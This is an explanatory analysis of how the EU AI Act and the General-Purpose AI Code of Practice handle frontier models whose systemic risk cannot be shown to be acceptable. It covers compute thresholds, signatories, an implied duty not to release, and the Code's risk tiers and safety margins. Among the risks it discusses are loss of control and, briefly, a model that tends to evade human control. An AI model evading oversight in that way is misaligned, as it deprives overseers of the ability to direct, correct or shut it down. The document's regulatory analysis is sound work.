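# The EU AI Act and general-purpose AI models whose systemic risk cannot be shown to be acceptable

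## The AI Act's rules for the most advanced models

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its articles concern AI systems, the Act's term for finished products such as software that sorts job applications. Chapter V concerns the models on which companies build these products, and a few of its articles apply only to the most capable models, which could do harm across a whole society. Their providers must look for such dangers and reduce them. But tests can miss dangers and safeguards can fail, so a company may do this work and still lack good evidence that its model is safe. What happens under EU law when nobody can show that a very capable model is safe enough?

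The Act binds every company that supplies a model in the EU. Article 55 requires the companies with the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate" the risks, but does not expressly ban release when mitigation is inadequate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), written by independent experts, is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the last of these, signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable.

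### Which models and which companies

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are familiar examples. The definition, in Article 3(63), excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content as requirements for every provider of a general-purpose model. The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

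The Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. The Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, gives the definition from Article 3(65) in *Article 55*, part of its annotated online copy of the Act. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

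The first part of the definition excludes the most risks. A model that invents a biography of a living person does harm, but much weaker models do the same, so that harm is arguably not systemic in the Act's sense. Guiding a novice through making a dangerous pathogen is a better candidate, because only very capable models could do it well.

The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The definition, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies whether or not the company charges for the model. Article 2(1) covers providers based outside the EU as well as those in it, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act. A developer in California or Hangzhou therefore becomes a provider under the Act once it places a model on the EU market,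 which means making it available there for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models treats companies that only adapt another company's model as providers only in exceptional cases.

The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises all these providers. The two are legally the same body, because Article 3(47) treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

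### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Under the current wording of Article 51, given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can fall into the systemic-risk class in two ways. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it. In making that decision, the Commission must weigh criteria including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the computation used in training, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Annex XIII*.

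Measuring capability takes time and is open to dispute, so Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one calculation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. CSET (2025), a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23, a hundred times lower, and names GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models above 10^25.

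A company knows how much compute it used to train a model without testing the model, but that amount is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a worse one each year as training methods improve. In recital 111, the legislators described the compute threshold as an initial one that should change with algorithms and hardware and be supplemented with benchmarks. Article 51(3) makes the Commission responsible for those changes, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The threshold is still 10^25 in the version of the Act in force since July 2026.

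Under Article 52, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of the point at which it becomes known that the model will meet it. A developer usually knows how large a training run will be, so the two weeks can begin before the training ends. If the Commission learns of a model that the provider failed to report, it may itself designate the model as one with systemic risk. Signatories to the Code must also confirm their Framework, the standing document on how they assess and mitigate systemic risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before the model goes on the market.

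A provider can contest the presumption, and should do so in its notification. It must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines add that the evidence must concern the model's capabilities, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Showing that the model has few users would therefore not be enough. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the class.

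Providers whose models the Commission has designated by its own decision can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, if they bring new and detailed reasons. Article 52 does not offer this reassessment to providers that have argued unsuccessfully against the presumption.

### Four duties and four risks

Once a model is in the class, Article 55(1) places four duties on its provider:

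- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from developing the model, from placing it on the market or from its use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, together with possible corrective measures.
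- It must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

The question of what to do with a model that may not be safe enough falls under the second duty, which is the least definite of the four. CSET calls the Act "relatively vague" here and finds it unclear what assessing and mitigating risks would mean in practice. Article 55 does not name the risks to be assessed.

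The Code fills that gap for signatories, who must always examine four systemic risks. The first is that a model helps people carry out attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The second is loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the model. The third is cyber offence, where a model helps with serious attacks on computer systems. The fourth is harmful manipulation, where a model is used to distort what people believe or do, on a large scale or in high-stakes decisions. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. A provider that has not signed has no such fixed list, but it would have trouble persuading the Commission that it had assessed systemic risk at EU level if it had ignored, say, cyber offence.

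### The timetable

The rules for general-purpose models came into effect in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists these stages and the dates for the rest of the Act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
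| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For the first year, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office before it gained powers such as requesting information and ordering recalls.

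In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the kind of model it was for. All three were already on the EU market, so their providers have until August 2027 to make them comply. For models first released in the EU since 2 August 2025, including the frontier models of late 2026, the duties applied from the day of release.

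In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment mainly delayed the requirements for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The amended Articles 111 and 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces in full, keep the August 2025 and August 2027 dates for general-purpose models. National Law Review likewise counts the systemic-risk obligations among the rules that continue as planned.

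The amendment's full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes Chapter V only in Article 56(6). Previously, the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, together assessed whether a code of practice was adequate. Now the Commission makes that assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The amendment also entitles the AI Office to adequate resources and widens its powers over AI systems, as distinct from models.

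### Who has signed

The Commission's public list of signatories held 21 names in September 2026. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission lists xAI separately, below the 21 names. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported a higher total of 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Commission's list does not record departures.

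The list does not break its 21 names down by chapter, so it does not fully show who signed the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code, that chapter is optional for providers that are not developing a systemic-risk model and do not intend to, which probably describes many of the smaller companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI appear to have signed all three chapters, since the Commission notes a partial signature only for xAI.

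Meta, the most prominent company not to sign the Code, announced its refusal in July 2025. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, so they have not made the Code's promise about acceptable risk. A company that has not signed is still bound by the Act. If it provides a systemic-risk model, it must demonstrate compliance in another adequate way, and the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

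### How many providers the drafters expected

The 22 signatories outnumber the providers that the drafters of the safety chapter expected it to cover, but the comparison is loose because some signatories have no systemic-risk model and some companies that may have one did not sign. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed throughout that "only about 5-15 providers" would be subject to the systemic-risk obligations. They expected so few because systemic risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and few companies work at that level.

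The compute threshold does not match that idea for long. Only a handful of models had reached it when the Act passed, but more will do so as chips get cheaper, while the most advanced models continue to improve. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. Most would be well behind the best models of their day, yet the law would presume that each carried systemic risk. Article 52 lets providers contest that presumption, but the process would be poorly suited to so many models because every provider must argue that its own model is an exception.

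The chairs wanted the Commission to act before that happened. It could raise the threshold or base it partly on capability, set up a fast and reliable procedure for contesting the presumption, and state as an enforcement priority that the obligations cover only risks specific to the frontier. The chairs wrote the safety chapter's demanding process of testing, justification and reporting for a dozen or so companies with large safety teams and models that might be dangerous. If the class fills up with older and weaker models, most determinations of acceptable risk will be easy, and the AI Office will have to find the hard cases among many more models.

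## Whether the Act itself forbids releasing a model with unacceptable risk

No provision of the Act expressly forbids a company from releasing a general-purpose model because its systemic risk is too high. Article 55(1)(b), where such a ban would belong, only requires companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", and sets no limit on the risk that may remain after mitigation. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a ban still follows from the purpose of this duty and from what it would take to fulfil it. The answer matters most for companies that have not signed the Code, and for signatories that might want to leave it.

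### The rest of Chapter V

The other articles on general-purpose models neither define an acceptable level of systemic risk nor make release depend on the AI Office's approval. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models belong to the systemic-risk class. A provider must notify the Commission of such a model but need not wait for a reply before releasing it. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright, and Article 56 covers codes of practice. Article 3(2) defines risk, for the whole Act, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but sets no limit on it.

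Chapter V contains one express precondition for release. Under Article 54, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative must verify that the provider has fulfilled its duties, including those in Article 55. If the representative considers the provider to be in breach, it must end the mandate and inform the AI Office immediately.

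A representative's resignation could become a modest obstacle to a reckless release, because the company would presumably need a new representative before launching its next model. But the representative works for the provider and checks compliance with Article 55, so the same question arises of how much mitigation Article 55 requires.

### Stricter wording elsewhere in the Act

The Act does set an acceptability test for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the provider has taken its measures, must be "judged to be acceptable" both for each hazard and for the system overall. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then control those it cannot eliminate. Article 9(8) also requires the provider to test the system before release,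 against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined in advance.

Article 9 does not give a figure for acceptable risk or specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable, though in practice this will usually be the provider. Article 9(3) also limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so a risk that nobody could reduce in those ways arguably falls outside it. Still, a high-risk system that fails the test cannot lawfully be put on the market, because it must first go through a conformity assessment, a procedure for demonstrating that it meets the requirements.

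The adopted text of the July 2026 amendment adds Article 75(1e), which makes the AI Office responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems before release, where the same company made the system and its underlying model and the law requires an outside assessor. Once the high-risk rules start to apply, the AI Office will be able to keep such a system off the market until it passes the assessment, but it has no equivalent role for the underlying model.

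The same amendment added a ban with the structure that Article 55 lacks. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even a company that never intended its system for this may not place it on the market if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' summary of the changes, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

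Another example concerns regulatory sandboxes, the supervised schemes in which companies try out AI systems before release. Article 57(11) lets national authorities suspend testing "if no effective mitigation is possible". So the legislators had considered that mitigation might fail, and for sandboxes they specified what authorities could then do.

All this supports an argument from silence: the legislators knew how to make release depend on acceptable risk or adequate safeguards, and they did not do so in Article 55. The Act's history supports the argument slightly. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed applying the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems once the Commission had adopted an implementing act (a Commission measure that sets uniform conditions for applying a law). The final Act regulates general-purpose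 models differently.

But the Act's silence on this question is weaker evidence than it would be in a carefully finished text. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no chapter on models. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission worked out much of Chapter V hurriedly in closed talks after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and they left the detail to codes of practice. They seem to have postponed the question rather than decided that companies may release a model whatever its risk. The contrast with Articles 5 and 9 therefore rules out an express ban but not an implied one.

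### The argument for an implied duty

A duty not to release can be built from the duty to mitigate. The argument is an inference from the Act, and a court could reject any of its steps:

1. A provider must mitigate systemic risk adequately. Mitigating it to some small extent is not enough.
2. The mitigation must be in place when the provider releases the model, and must stay in place afterwards.
3. For some models, no safeguard compatible with release would be adequate.
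4. The provider of such a model can comply only by withholding it.

One objection to reading Article 55(1)(b) as requiring adequate mitigation is that mitigating a risk means reducing it, so someone who has halved a risk has mitigated it. Article 55(1) uses the word "adequate" in point (d), on cybersecurity, but not in point (b), and the omission may be deliberate.

This reading would make compliance too easy. A company could release a model that coaches novices through making a pathogen, put a warning in the terms of use, and claim to have reduced the risk slightly. EU courts interpret a provision in light of its purpose and avoid readings that would deprive it of practical effect. The purposes in Article 1 include a high level of protection of health and safety, so a court would very probably find some minimum standard in Article 55.

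A court would not have to require zero risk to accept the argument that the Act forbids releasing a model with unacceptable risk. The argument's main weakness is that Article 55 doesn't indicate where the standard lies between a token warning and zero risk. A court could confidently find the warning inadequate, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts to misuse the model is good enough.

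**Mitigation at the time of release.** Supporters of an implied duty can point to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Recital 114 calls for model evaluations, especially before a model is first placed on the market, and for continuous mitigation throughout the model's lifecycle. Recital 115 repeats that providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks.

Recitals guide interpretation but cannot create duties. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model before release but mitigate its risks continuously. A provider might therefore argue that it complies by testing the model first and dealing with any problems as they come up. Recital 115 also provides for serious incidents that happen despite a provider's efforts to prevent them, which suggests that the legislators expected some risk to remain.

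Article 55 gives better support than the recitals do for reading the Act as forbidding the release of a model with unacceptable risk. It lists "the placing on the market" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and a company can hardly mitigate the risk of releasing a model if it only starts after the release. This is clearest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the company cannot get the copies back. A company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten its safeguards or switch the model off, so it has a better case for mitigating the risk after release.

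The Act exempts research and testing before release, but even if the duty began only at release, a provider with inadequate safeguards would be in breach from that moment.

The claim that no safeguard short of withholding a model is adequate faces an objection from proportionality, the principle in EU law that a measure must not go further than its aim requires. Under Article 56(2)(d), the measures in codes of practice must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. Instead of withholding a model, a company can restrict it to vetted customers, keep it on its own servers, remove the dangerous capability through further training, or monitor use more closely. Withholding a model also has drawbacks, such as preventing security teams from using it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

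Proportionality makes the duty rare, but I cannot see how it would abolish it.

Proportionality rules out withholding a model wherever a lesser measure would work, but the argument concerns only the cases where none does. The worse the possible harm, the more burdensome a measure can be and still be proportionate. Withholding a model also arguably counts as mitigating its risk, since releasing it only to vetted customers plainly does, and withholding it amounts to reducing the number of customers to zero.

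**Fines and legal certainty.** The last objection, which applies to the conclusion as a whole, is based on the principle of legal certainty: a company must be able to tell from the law which conduct will bring a penalty. A provider that infringes Article 55 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Yet it cannot tell from the words "assess and mitigate" that releasing a model may be unlawful.

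EU courts have upheld large fines under the broad prohibitions of competition law, partly because companies can take professional advice on what those prohibitions mean. AI developers can do the same, and they also have the Code and the Commission's guidelines. The Commission will use the guidelines to guide enforcement, but they are not legally binding, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) points out. A court might well refuse to let the Commission fine a company for exceeding a limit that appears only in a voluntary document.

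The objection is weaker against an order under Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model, because the order sets out what a specific company has to do, and any penalty for disobeying it comes later.

The implied duty is therefore most convincing when the possible harm is very severe, the provider's own tests show that the safeguards fail, and no narrower release would help. Article 55 does not settle the matter when competent evaluators disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough. The Court of Justice of the EU would make the final ruling, but that is probably years away because the Commission could not enforce these duties before August 2026.

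### The legal status of the Code

Signatories to the Code promise to proceed only if they have found the risks acceptable, a rule that Article 55 does not contain. How far that promise has legal force depends on several linked provisions.

Article 56 gives the AI Office the job of encouraging codes of practice, which should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code gains legal effect when the EU institutions assess it as adequate. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports that on 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice meets the requirements of both articles. Under Article 55(2), providers may then rely on the Code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists.

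Following the Code does not give a signatory a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators assume the company complies with the Act. Article 55(2) reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, and recital 41 of the 2026 amendment confirms that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Crowell & Moring's client note *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) had already warned that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Commentators have sometimes overstated the Code's effect, as CSET did in July 2025 when it wrote that the Code offered this presumption. A signatory has good evidence to show the Commission, but the Commission can still find that it falls short.

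Until July 2026, Article 56(6) of the Act allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union" (European Union, 2024). The Act never explained what general validity meant. It may have meant that an approved code would become the only way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had not signed it. The code's promise to proceed only with acceptable risk would then have come close to being a rule for all of them.

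The Commission appears never to have used the power, and the amendment deleted it. In recital 41, the legislators reasoned that codes have too limited a legal effect to need such approval, and that providers should be able to rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. The recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, almost certainly in error for Article 55(2).

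Under Article 56(9), if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may still adopt an implementing act with common rules for all providers on how to implement Articles 53 and 55. The paragraph also mentions the deadline of 2 August 2025, so it is unclear whether the AI Office could trigger this power by changing its mind about the present Code. Such rules could specify how providers must manage systemic risk. They could not add a ban that Article 55 does not already contain, because an implementing act may only implement the law. The dispute over the implied duty would therefore remain.

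Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. A standard covering Article 55 would replace the Code as the main route to compliance and, unlike the Code, would carry a presumption of conformity. It could include a test for acceptable risk, and a provider that met the test would have a strong case that it complied. A provider that did not meet it would still be allowed to demonstrate compliance in another way.

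No such standard seems close. The Commission had not requested one when the Code took effect, and the standardisation work required by the 2026 amendment concerns the high-risk rules.

The Code's official description is consistent with an implied duty but does not prove one. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025), another law firm's note, quotes a statement that the Code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones" or extending them. If that is right, one could argue that the promise to proceed only with acceptable risk must already be part of Article 55. This inference is weak because a recognised way of complying with a law is often stricter than the law's minimum, and companies accept the extra burden to be more certain that they comply.

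### When a signatory breaks the Code

A signatory that releases a model after finding its risk unacceptable breaks the Code's central promise. That does not in itself infringe the Act, because the Code creates no binding obligations. The Commission could fine the company for the release only if it showed a breach of Article 55 or another provision of the Act.

The company can no longer rely on the Code as evidence that it mitigates systemic risk, because it has departed from the Code on that point. It would have to demonstrate compliance by other means, as a company that never signed must.

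A signatory's position may be worse than a non-signatory's, because the signatory has put its own limit in writing. Its Framework contains the criteria it set in advance, and its Model Report contains its findings on the model. If these show that the model exceeded the limit, the Commission can use the provider's own judgement as the standard and hardly needs a general theory of how much mitigation Article 55 requires. The objection from legal certainty is also much weaker, because the provider knew exactly where the limit was.

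The company could answer that it had set a stricter limit than the law demands, and that the Act does not punish anyone for missing a voluntary target. This argument has some merit. Using a company's own limit as evidence against it also gives companies a reason to choose loose limits.

A signatory may also leave the Code before it releases the model. Its commitments under the Code would then no longer apply, and whether it could lawfully release the model would depend entirely on Article 55 and the strength of the implied duty.

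### Providers that have not signed

Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". It must show that it meets all four duties in Article 55(1), but it does not have to make an acceptance determination in the form the Code prescribes.

In practice, a company that does not follow the Code would still struggle to avoid the question of how much risk is acceptable. The gap analysis the Commission suggests would reveal if the company had no rule for deciding whether to release a model. CSET expects the Code to indicate the depth and rigour that regulators will look for in other approaches. The company might offer a different rule, for instance that the model's benefits outweigh its risks, or that it adds little to the danger from models already available. The Act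 neither endorses nor excludes such rules. But whichever rule it chose, the company would have to explain why its mitigation was sufficient, which is hard to do without some view of how much risk is tolerable.

The words "shall demonstrate" also mean that unclear evidence counts against the company, because a company that cannot tell whether its safeguards will hold has not demonstrated that its mitigation is adequate. In proceedings for a fine, however, the Commission has to prove the infringement, so the same evidence could be too weak for the company to show compliance or for the Commission to show a breach. Article 55(2) also does not oblige the company to wait for the Commission's assessment, so it could release the model first and defend the decision later.

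The Commission has responded mainly by announcing closer supervision of non-signatories. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also promise signatories increased trust, as Christoph reports, while other providers will have to supply more detailed information. Christoph argues that if the AI Office visibly treats the two groups differently, Meta will have to choose between signing the Code and accepting heavier scrutiny.

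## How the Code of Practice defines acceptable risk

Each signatory decides for itself whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and this "acceptance determination" determines whether it may proceed with the model. The procedure is set out in Commitments 2 to 4 of the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces in full, and not in the Act itself. The signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and compares the results with criteria it wrote in advance.

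### From scenarios to estimates

Under Commitment 2, a signatory starts with the four risks that the Code specifies, then lists other risks its model could pose and keeps those that count as systemic. It considers what the model can do, how the model tends to behave, and how it will be released, including the tools it can use and how many people will use it. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if the harm would spread faster than anyone could respond, would be hard to reverse, or could be caused by a few people.

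For each risk, the signatory then writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives examples in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows companies what a Framework under the Code might look like. In one, an AI system finds serious flaws in well-defended computer systems, and a worm exploiting them spreads through critical systems before anyone can strengthen the defences. A company can use a good scenario to decide what to test. For the worm, the model's ability to find unknown flaws matters much more than its ability to write a convincing phishing email.

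Commitment 3 covers the analysis, in which the signatory gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident data and forecasts, and runs evaluations of the model itself. The signatory then traces the path from the model's capabilities to the harm, which the Code calls risk modelling. Testers must try to get the best performance out of the model, at least matching the skill of the people who might misuse it, because a badly prompted model looks safer than it is. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

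At the end of the analysis, Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but leaves the format open. A signatory may give a probability range and a range of damage in euros, or simply rate the risk "moderate". Such a rating is hard to check, since two companies can mean very different things by "moderate". But numbers may be no better when there is little evidence to support them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control, and that a numerical score can create a false sense of precision.

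### Tiers that the provider sets in advance

The signatory compares its findings with its systemic risk tiers, which are levels of danger that it has defined in its Framework. Measure 4.1 sets three requirements for them:

- The provider must define the tiers in terms of what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk.
- The tiers must be measurable.
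- At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached.

METR's example tier for cyber offence meets the first two requirements. A model reaches it when, with 50% reliability, it can solve offensive hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Under the third requirement, the company must always have a tier above those its models have reached, so once its best model reaches the highest tier, it has to write a new one. For each risk with tiers, the company must also estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far.

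Reaching a tier doesn't by itself make a risk unacceptable. The Framework must describe the safeguards each tier calls for, and the company may still be able to proceed if those safeguards are good enough. In METR's example, a company with a model in the cyber tier would check customers' identities before giving them access to advanced hacking capabilities, monitor use for signs of crime, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter its inputs and outputs.

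An invented example shows how tiers and safeguards combine. Provider P, a signatory, has developed model M, which has reached P's tier for cyber offence and so counts as dangerous unless its safeguards hold. P wrote in its Framework that the safeguards are good enough if fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to misuse the model get past them. The Code itself contains no such number.

Capability is an imperfect measure of risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often leave out factors outside the model, such as the number and skill of attackers, and that a particular safeguard is harder to justify when the threshold isn't tied to a concrete harm. The Code partly meets this objection by requiring signatories to consider everything they learned in identifying and analysing a risk when they decide whether it is acceptable. But signatories don't have to include a probability of harm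 in their criteria. A signatory could estimate one under Measure 3.4 and still base its decision mainly on capability tests.

Some risks hardly fit the tier format. Signatories may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for the four specified risks. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so every signatory needs a measurable capability tier for it. METR wrote example tiers for the other three but left this one blank for companies to fill in, and it isn't obvious what they should write. A test can measure how far a model shifts opinions in an experiment, but that result is far from showing that the model could distort an election.

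### The safety margin and the overall risk

A signatory must add a safety margin when it applies its criteria, to account for three kinds of uncertainty. The sources of risk may change after the assessment, for instance if customers make M more capable by connecting it to better hacking tools. The assessment may be unreliable if testers failed to draw out the model's full capabilities or if similar assessments have been inaccurate. The safeguards may fail because attackers can bypass or disable them.

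Measure 4.1 requires the safety margin to be appropriate for the risk but does not specify its size. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave safety margins out of their thresholds. METR's example repeats the three kinds of uncertainty and commits to appropriate margins, again without a figure. In its November 2025 revision, METR added that it did not believe its example reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company that copied such wording would have met the Code's requirement in form, but nobody could tell from its Framework whether a given test result passes.

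Besides judging each risk, the signatory must judge the model's overall systemic risk, because risks that are tolerable one by one can be unacceptable together. If four independent risks each had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be almost 4%. The risks may also reinforce each other. For example, a model that is good at hacking and tends to evade human control is more worrying than a model with only one of those traits.

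The Code requires a process for judging whether overall risk is acceptable but, as METR notes, does not prescribe one. METR lists several approaches, including a ceiling for a whole type of outcome, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Ziosi and colleagues consider the judgement of overall risk underdeveloped throughout the industry, partly because nobody has a good way to combine a risk of mass casualties with a risk of eroded trust. They also find it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Measure 4.1 appears to settle this for signatories, because it requires each identified risk to be acceptable as well as the overall risk. A company therefore cannot offset an unacceptable cyber offence risk with a very low biological risk, although standards in some other fields accept such trade-offs.

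### Why the provider sets its own limit

Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and British nuclear power, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The regulator sets the limit in aviation, whereas signatories of the Code write their own criteria, but they must also justify how using them "ensures" that the risks are acceptable.

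The main argument for this arrangement is that the science is immature. The limit for aircraft rests on decades of data on engine and airframe failures. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics, so a figure that regulators chose today would be largely a guess. Models also differ. A limit on how often attackers get past the safeguards makes sense for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but much less for one that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. A fixed figure would also soon go out of date and could discourage companies from developing better measures than the one in the rules.

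One objection to letting companies set their own risk limits is that the company judging the risk also earns money from the release. CSET observed that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution, and it reported in 2025 that almost none of the companies that assessors had examined had defined acceptable risk thresholds. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, finds that no major regulatory framework has specified acceptable risk in measurable terms or shown how to verify compliance. It also cites the legal scholar Ebers, who objects that providers under the Act largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Self-set limits may also differ between companies, so one signatory could accept a model that another would hold back.

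The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to set a single number, but a weaker reason to leave the choice to the provider, because a regulator could judge uncertain evidence case by case, as medicines agencies do. The better explanation for leaving it to the provider is that the Act gives the AI Office no power to approve models before release, and a voluntary code could not create that power.

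The Code limits the provider's freedom by requiring it to define its criteria beforehand. CSET stresses that this stops providers from loosening the criteria to suit a particular release, but the protection is only partial. Signatories may update their Frameworks, and nothing in the Code expressly prevents P from raising its limit from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 after M does badly, so the protection is mostly that the change would look bad. P would have to justify the looser limit again, record the change and the reason for it in a changelog, and give the AI Office the new version of its Framework within five business days.

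### When the evidence is unclear

Tests of a model's safeguards can show that the risk is within the provider's limit, show that it is over the limit, or be inconclusive. The Code doesn't name inconclusive results as a separate category, so a reader could easily assume that a company stops only when it finds a risk unacceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the trigger for stopping roughly that way, as risks "found to be unacceptable", and METR's example company holds a model back if its process "reveals" that the risks are unacceptable or may soon be.

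Under Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice, signatories proceed only if the risks are "determined to be acceptable", and they must take further measures if the risks are "not determined to be acceptable". The second condition covers a company that has found the risks too high and also one that has assessed them carefully and still cannot tell whether they are acceptable. Neither may proceed until it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

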